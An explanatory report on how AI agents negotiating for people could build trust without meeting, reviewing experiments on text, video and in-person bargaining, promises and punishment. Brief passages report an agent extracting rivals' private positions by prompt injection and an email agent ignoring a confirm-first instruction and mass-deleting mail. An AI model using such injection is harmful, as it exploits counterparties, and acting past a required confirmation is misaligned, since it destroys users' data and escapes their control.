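# How AI agents negotiating for people could establish credible trust without personal contact

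## What is the trust problem when AI agents negotiate for people?

An AI agent is software that acts for someone, for example by searching shops, writing to a supplier, agreeing a price or paying. Most agents run on a large language model, a program that reads and writes ordinary text. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it negotiates for. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, meaning that side's principal and agent together.

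In most agreements, one side gives something up before the other does its part, and in the meantime it has to rely on a promise. People have long made this easier by meeting. They look at each other, talk, judge whom they are dealing with, and make promises that they mostly keep. Two AI agents exchanging text cannot do this in the same way, so each side needs another reason to believe the other.

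### Four parties and two kinds of trust

The simplest case has four parties: a buyer, the buyer's agent, a seller and the seller's agent. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind imagine a slightly larger one, in which two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Each has an agent informed of their preferences, such as a nearby beach or good public transport. Both agents bid through another agent that handles the booking. One gives way and the other pays it for the concession, without the two travellers ever communicating.

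A buyer who negotiates through an agent has to trust it to understand instructions, keep to the budget and look after the buyer's interests. The agent can fail at this even when the other side is honest. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a study in which agents bargained over consumer goods. One buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. Buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of profit. These figures come from models from 2025 or earlier and may not hold for current ones, but the gap between strong and weak agents may not close even if both improve.

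Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, describe a case that didn't involve bargaining. Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an email agent to confirm before acting. The inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting messages in bulk.

Approval screens, spending limits and activity logs are sensible responses to failures like these, but they do little to show whether the counterparty can be trusted. An agent that follows its instructions perfectly can still send money to a dishonest seller. The buyer also needs to know whether the seller has the goods, whether the seller's agent is authorized to speak for the seller, and whether the seller will deliver after being paid. Personal contact helps people build this trust, but agents must establish it another way.

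The two problems overlap because a hostile counterparty can attack the buyer's agent directly. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes an MIT-led research competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the high performers got opposing agents to reveal their private negotiating positions through prompt injection, which means planting text that another model mistakes for instructions.

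### What the buyer cannot see

Suppose the buyer's own agent works as it should. Three things about the seller may still be out of sight.

- **Type.** A party's type is its hidden disposition, such as whether it keeps agreements when breaking them pays. Judging this from how someone looks, speaks or acts before the decision is type detection.
- **Facts.** The item may be out of stock, broken or somebody else's property. A seller of excellent character can be wrong about the stock, and a crook can have a full warehouse.
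- **Later action.** Once the money has arrived, the seller decides whether to ship. The buyer will find out soon enough what the seller did, but too late to withhold payment.

These problems should be kept separate because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A genuine photograph of the warehouse shows whether the seller has the goods, but not whether the seller will ship them. Knowing a seller's type helps predict later actions only if the type stays the same until then. The seller has similar worries, since the buyer may lie about the budget or reverse the payment after the goods have shipped.

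### A worked example: paying first

A buyer pays 100 euros in advance for an item that is worth 140 euros to the buyer and costs the seller 80 euros to deliver. If the seller delivers, the buyer gains 40 euros and the seller gains 20. If the seller keeps the money and sends nothing, the buyer loses 100 euros and the seller gains 100, which is 80 more than the seller would gain by delivering.

Let *p* be the probability that the seller delivers. The buyer's expected gain is

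40*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 140*p* − 100.

This is zero when *p* = 100/140, or about 0.71. The buyer should pay only if delivery is at least about 71% likely. At 80% the buyer gains 12 euros on average, and at 60% the buyer loses 16. (The calculation assumes a single deal and a buyer who cares only about the average result. A buyer who could not afford to lose the 100 euros would want better odds.)

Distrust also hurts honest sellers. Suppose a seller would certainly deliver, but the buyer doesn't know this and puts the chance at 60%. The buyer turns down the deal, and the two lose the 60 euros they could have gained between them.

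Charging less lowers the chance of delivery the buyer needs, since that threshold is the price divided by 140. But an honest seller only breaks even at 80 euros, and at that price the buyer still needs a 57% chance of delivery. A cheating seller can charge even less because it has no delivery to pay for, so a very low price may be a reason for more suspicion.

The example is a one-sided relative of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of how two parties can each act sensibly and both end up worse off. To get the full version, let the buyer and seller act at the same moment, each without seeing what the other does. Their gains and losses in euros are then:

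| | Seller ships | Seller does not ship |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | buyer +40, seller +20 | buyer −100, seller +100 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | buyer +140, seller −80 | buyer 0, seller 0 |

The buyer does better by not paying, whether or not the seller ships. The seller likewise does better by not shipping, whether or not the buyer pays. Both then get nothing, although both would have been better off if the buyer had paid and the seller had shipped. Breaking an agreement or exploiting the other side's cooperation for one's own gain is called defection. Payment in advance removes the buyer's chance to defect but not the seller's. A buyer who expects the seller to be purely self-interested will therefore not pay, and the trade still fails.

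### Promises, commitments and checks

Suppose the seller's agent writes that the item will ship on Friday. The message costs nothing to send, commits nobody, and can't be checked by the buyer. Economists call this cheap talk. It can still be useful when both sides want the same outcome. For example, a seller has no reason to lie about which of two delivery slots is free. But a dishonest seller has every reason to promise delivery just as an honest one would, so the promise alone gives the buyer little reason to raise the estimated chance of delivery from 60% to 71%.

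A commitment removes the seller's option of breaking the promise or makes breaking it unprofitable. In the example, any arrangement that is sure to cost a defecting seller more than 80 euros is enough, because even a seller with no scruples then does better by delivering. The buyer no longer needs to know the seller's type, but does need to know that the arrangement will work.

The difference between a promise and a commitment already matters to people who use personal AI agents. Meta promises to keep what users tell Muse, its personal agent, out of its advertising systems, and it plans a later version in which Meta itself cannot see the data. Until that version arrives, the promise is "a policy rather than a property of the system" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*), and Meta can change it.

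Verification means checking a claim without relying on the word of the party making it. For example, the buyer's agent might ask the delivery firm whether it has the parcel. Such checks work better for present or past facts than for future choices, since a buyer can't check on Monday what a seller will decide on Friday. Software may partly solve this problem, because a buyer could in principle ask which program will make the decision and examine it.

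People also learn from cues, which are information that someone gives off unintentionally, such as a pause before the answer about delivery, a shaky voice, or dust on the shelves of a shop that claims brisk trade. A signal is something a party does or sends to inform, such as a guarantee or a warehouse receipt. The observer may believe a cue because the other side did not produce it for effect, though this reason weakens once people learn that others are watching for it and start to control it. A signal needs some other reason to be believed, and one such reason is its cost. A costly signal informs because a dishonest party would lose more by sending it than they would gain, a condition that economists make exact in signalling models.

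### How far agents already buy and bargain

By late 2026 large companies were selling agents that shop for ordinary people, and at least one advertised that its agent could negotiate. Meta (2026) launched Muse in the United States in September. The company says Muse can open a browser for users, fill out forms and "negotiate on their behalf", and it lists selling a car for more and lowering a bill among the benefits. Muse asks its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

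OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, followed on 29 September, at first only for Pro subscribers. On 2 December OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples that include spotting a rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, and starting a refund request under a shop's price-match policy once the user approves. These tasks are closer to shopping around and claiming money owed than to haggling.

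Dots can also pay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment system, developed with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that requires a security check for every purchase. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and the approval leaves a record of what the user allowed. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits they set on spending, category or time period. A user might then never look at the individual seller.

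When an agent buys from a shop, much of the trust in the seller still comes from older institutions. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item. Muse can pay through Link, a Stripe payment service that covers lost or damaged goods on eligible purchases. Trust is harder to establish in a private car sale, or in a supply contract that depends on what a firm does next year.

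Businesses have gone further in supplier contracts. PYMNTS reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting terms are binding, though it cites no statement from the companies. Deals between two agents appear to be at an earlier stage. In June 2026, Stewart Gloster and colleagues wrote of the "early foundations" of agent-to-agent exchange.

Some counterparties refuse to deal with agents at all. Constantin notes that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets. *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes retailers deciding how, or whether, to let agents in. These companies may have commercial motives that have little to do with trust. Still, a blanket ban shuts out honest agents along with dishonest ones, much as the buyer in the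 example turns away an honest seller rated at 60%. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers also say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

### What changes when agents replace people

Speed is the most obvious change. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", similar to share trading in which algorithms respond to the market in fractions of a second. They argue that real-time human oversight will often be impossible, and point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. Fraud could speed up as well. If a thousand buyers' agents each pay the 100 euros within a minute, a cheating seller holds 100,000 euros before the first delivery is due. But a fast agent that costs little to run can also make checks on a 100-euro purchase that no person would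 find worth the time.

A principal can also copy an agent, which makes a bad reputation easier to escape than it is for a human negotiator. A seller can shut down one agent and start an identical one under a new name, or run hundreds at once. Copying can also help the buyer, because the conduct of one copy is evidence about the others, but only if the buyer can establish that they are copies and have the same instructions.

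That proviso is hard to meet, because the seller can alter an agent's instructions between deals. Suppose an agent has delivered on its last fifty sales, and on the fifty-first the seller adds a line telling it to take the money and send nothing. The agent's name, underlying model and polite manner all stay the same. A reliable human trader can also turn dishonest under pressure, but a person's character does not usually change overnight on somebody else's order, which is much of why getting to know a person is valuable. An agent's behavior can change that way, so the buyer's estimate of 71% or 90%, even if sound when made, may be worthless a day later.

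Finally, an agent has no body, so it does not blush or stammer when the buyer asks about the delivery date, and it will not feel awkward if it meets the buyer again. The human seller may well have all of these reactions, but the buyer is not there to see them. The buyer's agent receives mostly text, which the seller's agent can produce in any tone and quantity at almost no cost.

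## How much does meeting in person help, compared with video and text?

People who bargain by chat have only text, much as most agents do, so they are the closest human comparison for what agents lose by not meeting in person. Researchers have measured this loss by giving groups or pairs the same task and changing how they talk. When somebody can profit from cheating, people generally cooperate less by text than in person, and live video recovers most of the difference. *The Effect of Virtual Communication Channels on Human Behavior* (Walther, 2025) reviews 21 experiments and reaches roughly this conclusion, but the results are uneven and Walther finds no agreed explanation for them.

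In 1998, Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested whether people cooperate less over text simply because it makes it harder to work out what to do. Five-person groups played a game after talking either in person or by e-mail. Walther reports that the groups that met cooperated more when each player could gain at the others' expense. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed the game so that self-interest and group interest no longer conflicted. This suggests that the e-mail groups understood the game well enough, and that confusion doesn't explain their lower cooperation.

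### One game, four channels

The most detailed comparison is *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development* (2002) by Bos, Olson and colleagues. They put 198 people, mostly students and all strangers to one another, in groups of three. In each of 30 rounds, every player received 30 tokens worth a cent each. A player who invested tokens alone got back double. Tokens put in a common pot tripled, but the three players shared the pot equally, regardless of who had contributed.

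Each player earned 90 tokens in a round if all three put everything in the pot, and 60 if all three invested alone. But a player who invested alone while the other two put everything in the pot earned 120, and the other two earned 60 each. Every five rounds, the top earner also won a bonus of 90 tokens, so holding back even a little could pay well.

The groups talked after every fifth round. Some met in person, and others used video, a telephone conference or text chat. The researchers set up the video carefully, giving each partner a separate monitor with a camera on top, so that players could almost look each other in the eye and could see who was looking at whom. The telephones were cheap consumer models.

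Text groups earned significantly less than groups on any of the other three channels, and they also reported less trust afterwards. Earnings in person, by video and by telephone did not differ significantly. (Sixty-six groups played, and the results cover 62 of them.)

Average earnings don't show two weaknesses of video and telephone, which Bos and colleagues call delayed trust and fragile trust. Groups that met in person cooperated at a high level from their first conversation. Video and telephone groups started lower and caught up only late in the game, while text groups barely improved. Groups that did not meet also seemed more inclined to hedge, for instance by agreeing to invest only half their tokens for the next five rounds. Seventeen of the 48 remote groups made such partial agreements, compared with two of the 14 that met, but the difference was not statistically significant.

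Trust was fragile and wore off between conversations. Cooperation peaked in the round after each discussion, then fell as one player broke the agreement and the others retaliated. It fell more steeply in groups that did not meet in person, even when the researchers left out the text groups. They suggest that distance makes people less aware of others and less inhibited about letting them down. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately.

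The finding about text is the firmest of these results. The evidence that trust was delayed and fragile is weaker, because it comes from a round-by-round analysis of channels whose overall earnings did not differ significantly. Still, both problems matter for a buyer who has to pay a stranger first. That buyer never reaches the later rounds in which video and telephone groups caught up, and the seller can cheat after the conversation has ended.

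### Hearing, seeing and getting a reply

It is unclear whether voice alone is enough. In 2000, Drolet and Morris proposed that meeting helps because it builds rapport, but they noted that the evidence for an advantage over the telephone was mixed. The telephone groups in the Bos experiment did about as well as the video groups. But in a 2003 experiment by Brosig, Ockenfels and Weimann, which Walther describes, groups of four talked for ten minutes and then played ten rounds of a similar game. Video groups cooperated as much as groups that met, and both did significantly better than groups with only an audio link. The results may differ because the Bos groups could talk again every five rounds, which gave telephone groups repeated chances to repair a broken agreement.

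Seeing a face did little by itself. Brosig and colleagues also let the members of some groups see each other without talking, and these groups cooperated no more than groups that had no contact at all. People seem to need a conversation in which the other side responds.

A small experiment on video calls supports the same conclusion. In *How video calls affect mimicry and trust during interactions* (Diana, Juárez-Mora and colleagues, 2023), each participant faced someone secretly working for the researchers, either in person, on a live video call, or in a recording that the participant believed was live. The participant then chose how much of 10 euros to give that person, knowing that the amount would triple and that the other person would decide how much to return. Participants gave about as much after a live call as after meeting in person, and less after the recording.

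The final sample was only 20 people, which Diana and colleagues say is too few to show that calls and meetings are equally good. Both people also sat in the same laboratory, even during the calls. Because the partner was not really playing, the experiment measured how much people trusted their partner but could not test whether partners would have been trustworthy.

A larger experiment from Münster supports the finding about live video. In *Building Negotiator Trust Through Social Presence* (Sondern and Hertel, 2023), 320 people negotiated a work contract in pairs, either in person or by videoconference. Trust, economic results and negotiation time did not differ significantly overall between the two channels. The channel did affect trust indirectly, by changing how present the other person felt.

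Some older findings against video may reflect poor equipment. Rockmann and Northcraft (2008) found that video matched meeting in person in one game but did no better than text in another. Walther points out that the video in that study refreshed only every three or four seconds. Viewers would have missed most changes of expression.

### Bargaining, honesty and broken agreements

Investment games leave out much of what happens in a negotiation, since nobody has to settle a price or reveal what a deal is worth to them. Valley, Moag and Bazerman studied bargaining directly in 1998. They found that people were more honest and more likely to reach an agreement when they bargained face to face than in writing, according to a review by Raveendhran, Kim and Ryu, *The Role of Digital Channels in Predicting Objective and Subjective Negotiation Outcomes* (2022). Other research in the review found that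 people who cannot see each other compete harder and show more hostility.

Honesty can be worth money to both sides. When neither the buyer nor the seller knows what an item is worth to the other, each has a reason to exaggerate, and theory predicts that they will miss some trades that would have benefited both. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found that pairs who talked first did better than the theory allows, especially if they talked in person. They did so by agreeing on a single price that reflected both sides' valuations, which is hard if either side lies about its own.

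Text is often anonymous as well, which makes it hard to separate their effects. *I Can't Lie to Your Face* reports that even minimal face-to-face contact made people more honest than an anonymous exchange did, and the researchers ruled out fear of retaliation as the reason. But in a bargaining experiment that Walther reviews, McGinn and colleagues (2003) disclosed everyone's identity on both channels, and pairs who wrote to each other were then about as likely to trade as pairs who met. If anonymity is part of the problem, agents could recover some of what is lost without face-to-face contact by proving whom they act for.

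In the experiments most similar to paying a seller in advance, one person moves first and the other decides how to respond. Brosig, Weimann and Yang ran one in 2004. Pairs talked by video or anonymous text before playing a two-stage bargaining game, and most agreed to split the money equally. According to Walther, first movers behaved much the same after either, but second movers broke the agreement four times as often after text as after video. In two trust games from 2010, people who had communicated by text were likewise trusted about as much as people who had met, but they gave less back.

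This is a problem for the first mover, who does not seem to allow for the greater risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the seller in the earlier pay-first example would deliver 80% of the time after a meeting but 65% after a chat. A buyer who is equally confident in both cases will pay in both, gaining 12 euros on average after a meeting and losing 9 after a chat.

In *Communication, Expectations and Trust* (Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk, 2020), however, anonymous chat increased the amount people entrusted to a partner about as much as talking in person did. A sender had 10 dollars and could pass any part of it to a receiver, who got three times that sum and decided how much to return. Participants played once, talked for ten minutes in groups of four, either in person or by anonymous chat, and played again with somebody from their group. The average sum sent rose from $5.83 to $9.17 after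 talking in person and from $6.67 to $9.83 after chatting. Receivers then returned 59% of the money after talking in person and about 63% after chatting.

With only 12 pairs on each channel, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But the same researchers had also found no difference between channels in a group investment game in 2018. Walther suggests that people may have grown used to dealing with each other online, so older experiments make text look worse than it now is.

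The 2022 experiments by Raveendhran and colleagues also found no significant difference between video and text on issues where both negotiators could gain by trading concessions. In the experiments, 252 business students negotiated job offers in pairs over Zoom, using either video or the chat window. The offer covered eight issues. The candidate cared more about the bonus, for example, and the recruiter cared more about insurance, so both could gain if each gave way on the issue that mattered less to them. On the issues that allowed such trades, negotiators averaged 6,660 points by video and 6,581 by text in the first experiment, and 6,425 and 6,270 in the second.

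People enjoyed negotiating more by video, liked their partners more and felt better able to read them. In the second experiment, they rated that ability 4.7 out of 7 by video and 2.9 by text. The researchers conclude that the channel may mainly change how a negotiation feels.

However, the points comparison leaves out pairs that failed to reach a deal, and failing can be worse than reaching a mediocre deal. Seventeen pairs failed by text and four by video, which is roughly a quarter of the text pairs and one in sixteen of the video pairs. Because the channels were assigned at random, text probably did make failure more likely, though not necessarily because of distrust. Typing is slow, and in the second experiment the researchers asked chat users to write as if they were sending e-mail.

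### Strangers, partners and rivals

Some of the disagreement between earlier studies may come from differences in the attitudes negotiators brought with them. Swaab, Galinsky and colleagues grouped the studies by attitude in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. Kellogg Insight's *Sight Over Sound* (2011) describes their findings.

Seeing and hearing each other helped people who came with a neutral attitude, typically strangers. It gave them more to learn from and helped them trust each other enough to share information. It made no difference to people who already meant to cooperate, because they read each other's messages generously anyway. It made results worse for people who were hostile or out for themselves, because faces and voices also convey anger and contempt. For tense talks, the researchers recommend less direct communication and a mediator.

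Shared history may explain why one meeting can have a lasting effect. Olson and Olson (2000) describe experiments in which people did a team-building exercise in person the day before they played an investment game by e-mail. Without that exercise, e-mail was the worst channel, and players mostly looked after themselves. Diana and colleagues cite the same line of research, by Elena Rocco, as showing that trust broke down online unless a short meeting came first. Two companies whose managers know each other may therefore lose little by leaving the details to agents. Two principals in a bitter dispute might gain from using agents, if the agents don't pass on insults.

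The model fits the Münster result, because in-person talks and videoconferences both let people see and hear each other. It fits the 2020 trust game less well, because the students did as well by anonymous chat as in person, although nothing suggests that they arrived with a cooperative history. Galinsky's claim to Kellogg Insight that the model resolves all the contradictory data is therefore too strong. The neutral case is the one that applies to agents buying from unfamiliar sellers, and in that case the pooled evidence favors richer channels.

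### When players can punish each other

In all of these experiments, people who broke an agreement faced at most a partner's anger or refusal to cooperate in later rounds. Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, added a direct penalty. Their participants were undergraduates at Brown University, who played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round a player received 10 experimental dollars and decided how many to put into a group account. Every dollar in the account paid 40 cents to each of the four members. A player who contributed *c* dollars, in a group that contributed *T* dollars in total, therefore earned

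(10 − *c*) + 0.4*T*.

Each player earned 16 dollars if everyone contributed everything, and kept 10 if nobody contributed. A free-rider who contributed nothing while the others contributed everything earned 22, and the others earned 12 each.

Some groups could not communicate at all. Some could only exchange numbers, as proposals for what they might contribute. Others used an anonymous chat room before rounds one, four and seven, and others met for five minutes before the first round. Half of the treatments added punishment. After seeing what each member had contributed, a player could pay 25 cents to take a dollar away from somebody else. Average contributions, out of 10 dollars, were as follows:

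| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **No communication** | 4.75 | 6.93 |
| **Numbers only** | 4.68 | 6.72 |
| **Anonymous chat** | 8.14 | 9.59 |
| **Face to face** | 9.62 | 9.77 |

Without punishment, groups that met contributed $1.48 more than groups that chatted. With punishment, the gap fell to 18 cents and was no longer close to statistical significance.

Trust built through chat was fragile here too, but the threat of punishment made it more stable. In chat groups without punishment, average contributions dropped to $7.75 in round three and $6.92 in round six, just before the next conversation, and to $5.21 in the last round. Bochet and colleagues suspect that some players cheated shortly before a chat because they expected to talk their way back into favor. One player went from contributing 10 dollars to contributing nothing, then begged the others to believe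 it had been a typing error. When players could punish each other, chat groups contributed an average of $9.50 in round three, $9.79 in round six and $8.75 in the last round.

This suggests that enforcement can partly replace personal contact. Meeting in person seems to have made people unwilling to break an agreement, while punishment made breaking it expensive. A player who kept all $10 gained $6 by doing so, and the other three could wipe out that gain for a combined $1.50. The threat of a penalty therefore bound even selfish players, much as a commitment would.

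Punishment could not replace conversation. Groups that could punish but not talk contributed only $6.93, and letting them exchange numbers did not help. About a quarter of the relevant chat messages worked out the best strategy, and most of the rest were promises to follow it or encouragement. The chat groups needed to talk to reach an agreement, and they needed penalties to protect it. This result is encouraging for AI agents because they can already communicate in words.

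There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Even without punishment, the difference between chatting and meeting was not quite significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.065), and it largely depended on one chat group that did badly. In each version of the game, only eight groups met in person, compared with 12 that chatted. Groups that met were already contributing almost everything, so punishment could do little to raise their contributions. The chat groups also talked three times while the others met once, which may have made chat look more effective than it is. Punishment did significantly raise contributions within the chat groups (*p* = 0.039), which is the better evidence that it mattered.

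A contract between strangers is also a harder case than this game. Every player saw what the others had contributed, whereas a buyer and a seller may disagree about whether the goods arrived in the promised condition. Somebody then has to establish the facts before imposing a penalty. Players also couldn't take the money and disappear, as a dishonest seller might after receiving 100 euros. They were students at the same university, sitting in the same room and playing for about 25 real dollars, so they may have felt some goodwill toward each other even though the chat was anonymous. The rules banned threats and offers of side payments, although penalties and compensation are a large part of contracts.

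The players were also poor judges of whom to punish. In the groups that could punish but not talk, 22% of the penalties fell on people who had contributed more than their group's average, perhaps out of revenge or spite. Generous players who were punished tended to contribute less in the next round. Chat did not appear to solve the problem. Penalties also used up money, so chat groups earned about the same per round with punishment ($14.93) as without it ($14.88), even though they contributed far more with it. An enforcement system for agents would have to identify the guilty party more reliably, and at a lower cost, before honest traders gained much from it.

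## What do people learn from each other in person?

Talking face to face before a decision could make two people more likely to cooperate, for several reasons. They form an opinion of each other. They make promises, which they may then feel bound to keep. The other person also stops being anonymous, so cheating may feel worse. AI agents that communicate by text can make promises but can't show each other a face, so it matters which of these effects leads people to cooperate.

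He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, designed an experiment in Amsterdam to separate them. They paired people for a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each earned 8 euros, and if both defected, each earned 4. If only one defected, that player took 12 euros and the other got nothing. The contact between the players varied:

| Contact with the partner | When players chose | Share who cooperated |
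|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds in silence | Before meeting | 21% |
| Ten seconds in silence | After meeting | 24% |
| Two minutes of talk without promises | After meeting | 43% |
| Two minutes of free talk | After meeting | 77% |

Players who chose before meeting their partner still knew they would meet afterwards, which He and colleagues arranged so that worries about being recognized later would affect everyone. Seeing the partner first added only three points, which could easily be due to chance. Brosig and colleagues had also found no gain when people saw each other without talking.

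The ban on promises covered any statement that would become a lie if the speaker then chose differently. Players couldn't say they would cooperate, but they could discuss fairness or chat about their studies and hobbies. Of the 334 participants, the researchers analyzed 276, leaving out friends and pairs who broke the rules. Including everyone raises cooperation after the silent meeting to 33% but otherwise changes little.

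### How much of the gain is type detection?

Free talk raised cooperation by 56 points. To separate the causes of this gain, He and colleagues asked players how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. Players who expected cooperation were much more likely to cooperate themselves, so a conversation could raise cooperation simply by making players more optimistic about their partners.

The researchers first calculated how often players at each level of optimism cooperated when they could not make promises. They then used these rates to predict that 62.4% of the players who had talked freely would have cooperated if only their optimism mattered. The actual rate was 14.6 points higher. He and colleagues attribute this difference, which is 26% of the gain in cooperation, to commitment, meaning that players cooperated because they had given their word. They attribute the other 74% to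 type detection.

The estimate seems to have changed little on publication. The published abstract of *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (2017) gives no percentages but still attributes the largest part of the gap to detection. *Social gaze dynamics in teams* (Nieken and Reuscher, 2026) puts detection's share at 73.3% in its summary of the research.

But 74% is probably too high if detection means judging a partner's character. Only 22 of the 41 points that He and colleagues attribute to detection appeared when players talked without promises. The other 19 appeared once players could promise, and promises strongly predicted cooperation. Of the 74 players who talked freely, 61 made a promise and 54 of those cooperated, compared with only three of the 13 who made no promise.

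Some of the extra optimism came before players could detect anything about their partners. Players who knew they would be able to talk freely put their partner's chance of cooperating at 52% before they had met, compared with 38% among players who had to choose before meeting. Those expecting to talk presumably thought promises would work. A player may also trust a promise because it will bind the partner, whatever the partner's character, and the calculation counts that trust as detection too. Finally, players reported their optimism after choosing, so some defectors may have given a low figure to justify defecting.

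If we attribute everything that changed when the researchers allowed promises to the promises themselves, they account for 34 of the 56 points, or about 61%. The true share is probably between 26% and 61%. A higher share would be better for agents, because promises can be typed. However, He and colleagues did not test written promises, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the effect would remain in text.

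### How well do people judge strangers?

People can tell cooperators from defectors somewhat better than chance, but the advantage is usually small. In the classic experiment (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993), 99 people talked for 30 minutes in groups of three, knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow, and then predicted what the other two would do. They were right 11 percentage points more often than chance. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes this design and reports three similar experiments. The first found no sign that people could predict cooperation, but pooling all six available studies confirmed that they could do so better than chance.

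How impressive this is depends on what counts as chance. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, point out a problem with the usual benchmark. If a share *q* of players cooperate, and someone predicts cooperation at random for a share *p* of them, the expected share of correct predictions is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Suppose 70% of people cooperate and observers predict cooperation 70% of the time. Random predictions would then be right 58% of the time, but someone who always predicted cooperation would be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the people involved. Observers who beat random prediction by 11 points would be right 69% of the time, slightly worse than always predicting cooperation. Belot and colleagues conclude that, by this tougher standard, the observers in Frank's experiment and similar early studies did no better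 than chance.

A fairer test compares the average estimate people give for partners who cooperate with the average they give for partners who defect. Anyone who gives everybody the same estimate scores zero. Belot and colleagues applied this test to a Dutch television show in which two finalists each chose whether to share a prize, typically around 1,700 euros, or try to take it all. The 169 people who watched episodes for the study, mostly students, gave estimates only 7 points higher for finalists who shared than for those who tried to take everything. In Amsterdam, where players judged a partner they had just met, the difference was close to zero after a silent meeting, 16 points after a conversation without promises (just short of statistical significance), and 37 points after free talk.

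The television show also suggests that how a promise comes about matters. Finalists who volunteered a promise to share were more likely to share than finalists who made no promise. Viewers rightly took such promises as a good sign, but they couldn't tell which ones were lies. When the host asked finalists about their intentions, they always said they would share, so the answer itself was uninformative. Yet viewers had some success in telling honest answers from lies, perhaps because the question surprised the finalists.

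*How private is private information?* (Belot and van de Ven, 2016) tested something closer to a sale. A seller drew a red or black card and met a buyer, who could not see the card. The buyer earned 20 euros for choosing the right color, and the seller earned 20 euros if the buyer chose red. Even though they met the buyer in person, sellers with a black card told the truth only about 11% of the time.

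When sellers recommended red, buyers followed the advice 62% of the time if it was true and 50% of the time if it was false. Guessing would have produced no difference, and the 12-point gap rose to 19 points when buyers were most confident. Giving buyers another 90 seconds to question the seller did not clearly help. Some buyers did not seem to be better than others at spotting lies, since those who did well in one half of the experiment had no advantage in the other half. Sellers' success was only modestly more consistent.

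An impression this weak would not be enough for the buyer in the pay-first example, who thinks delivery is 60% likely and needs 71%. Suppose the buyer forms a good impression of 62% of honest sellers and 50% of dishonest ones. After a good impression, the chance of delivery becomes

(0.60 × 0.62) / (0.60 × 0.62 + 0.40 × 0.50) ≈ 65%.

A promise could be stronger evidence. In Amsterdam, 54 of the 57 free-talking players who cooperated had made a promise, compared with seven of the 17 who defected. At those rates, a promise would raise the buyer's estimate from 60% to about 78%, and paying would make sense. This calculation treats the promise purely as evidence, although some players may have cooperated because they had promised. It also works only if many dishonest sellers don't promise delivery. If every seller promises it, the estimate stays at 60%.

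In *Predicting Dishonesty When the Stakes Are High* (Zak, Barraza and colleagues, 2022), 75 adults played a trust game in which they could leave with as much as $530. The researchers encouraged them to make commitments, then had each pair talk privately for two minutes. All but one person promised to cooperate, but about 31% broke their promise when they moved first, and 28% when they moved second.

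Zak and colleagues also took blood samples and measured how much participants sweated. First movers who later broke their promise showed more stress during the conversation. A statistical model that combined these measurements with age, gender and income correctly classified 86.2% of first movers, compared with 69% for always predicting that they would keep their word. For second movers, the model was correct 74.1% of the time, barely better than the 72% from always making that prediction.

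Partners could not see each other's hormone levels, so these results don't show that people can read such signs. The weak result for second movers is also discouraging for buyers, because a seller who has already been paid is in the second mover's position. Zak and colleagues suggest that second movers who broke a promise did not yet know they would when they made it. If so, watching them more closely during the conversation would not have helped. The evidence is mixed, though, because in another of the researchers' models, the stress hormone was linked to broken promises in both roles.

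### Why people keep promises that nobody enforces

Even with hundreds of dollars at stake, around 70% of people kept their word, and in Amsterdam almost 90% did. They gave up money to do so, and nobody would have punished them for cheating.

One explanation for why people keep promises is guilt. Charness and Dufwenberg argued in 2006 that people dislike falling short of what they believe someone else expects of them. A promise raises the other person's expectations, so breaking it causes more guilt. On this account, a promise matters only because breaking it would disappoint the other person.

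Vanberg proposed in 2008 that people care about the promise itself, as well as feeling guilty about disappointing someone's expectations. To separate the two explanations, he let pairs exchange messages and then gave some players a new partner, who did not know about the switch and might have received a promise from somebody else. The new partners expected just as much as the original ones, so guilt should have been equally strong. But players were more likely to act generously toward someone they had personally made a promise to.

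This is a problem when an agent makes the promise. If the seller's agent says the item will ship on Friday, the human seller has not personally promised anything. The seller may feel no more bound than Vanberg's players did by a stranger's promise. The seller may also feel less guilt if they never think about the buyer.

Promises may also have no effect on behavior, and trustworthy people may simply make more of them. An experiment by Ismayilov and Potters (2014), described by He and colleagues, points this way. People tended to keep a written promise even when they knew their partner had never received it, but people who had only exchanged irrelevant messages were about as trustworthy.

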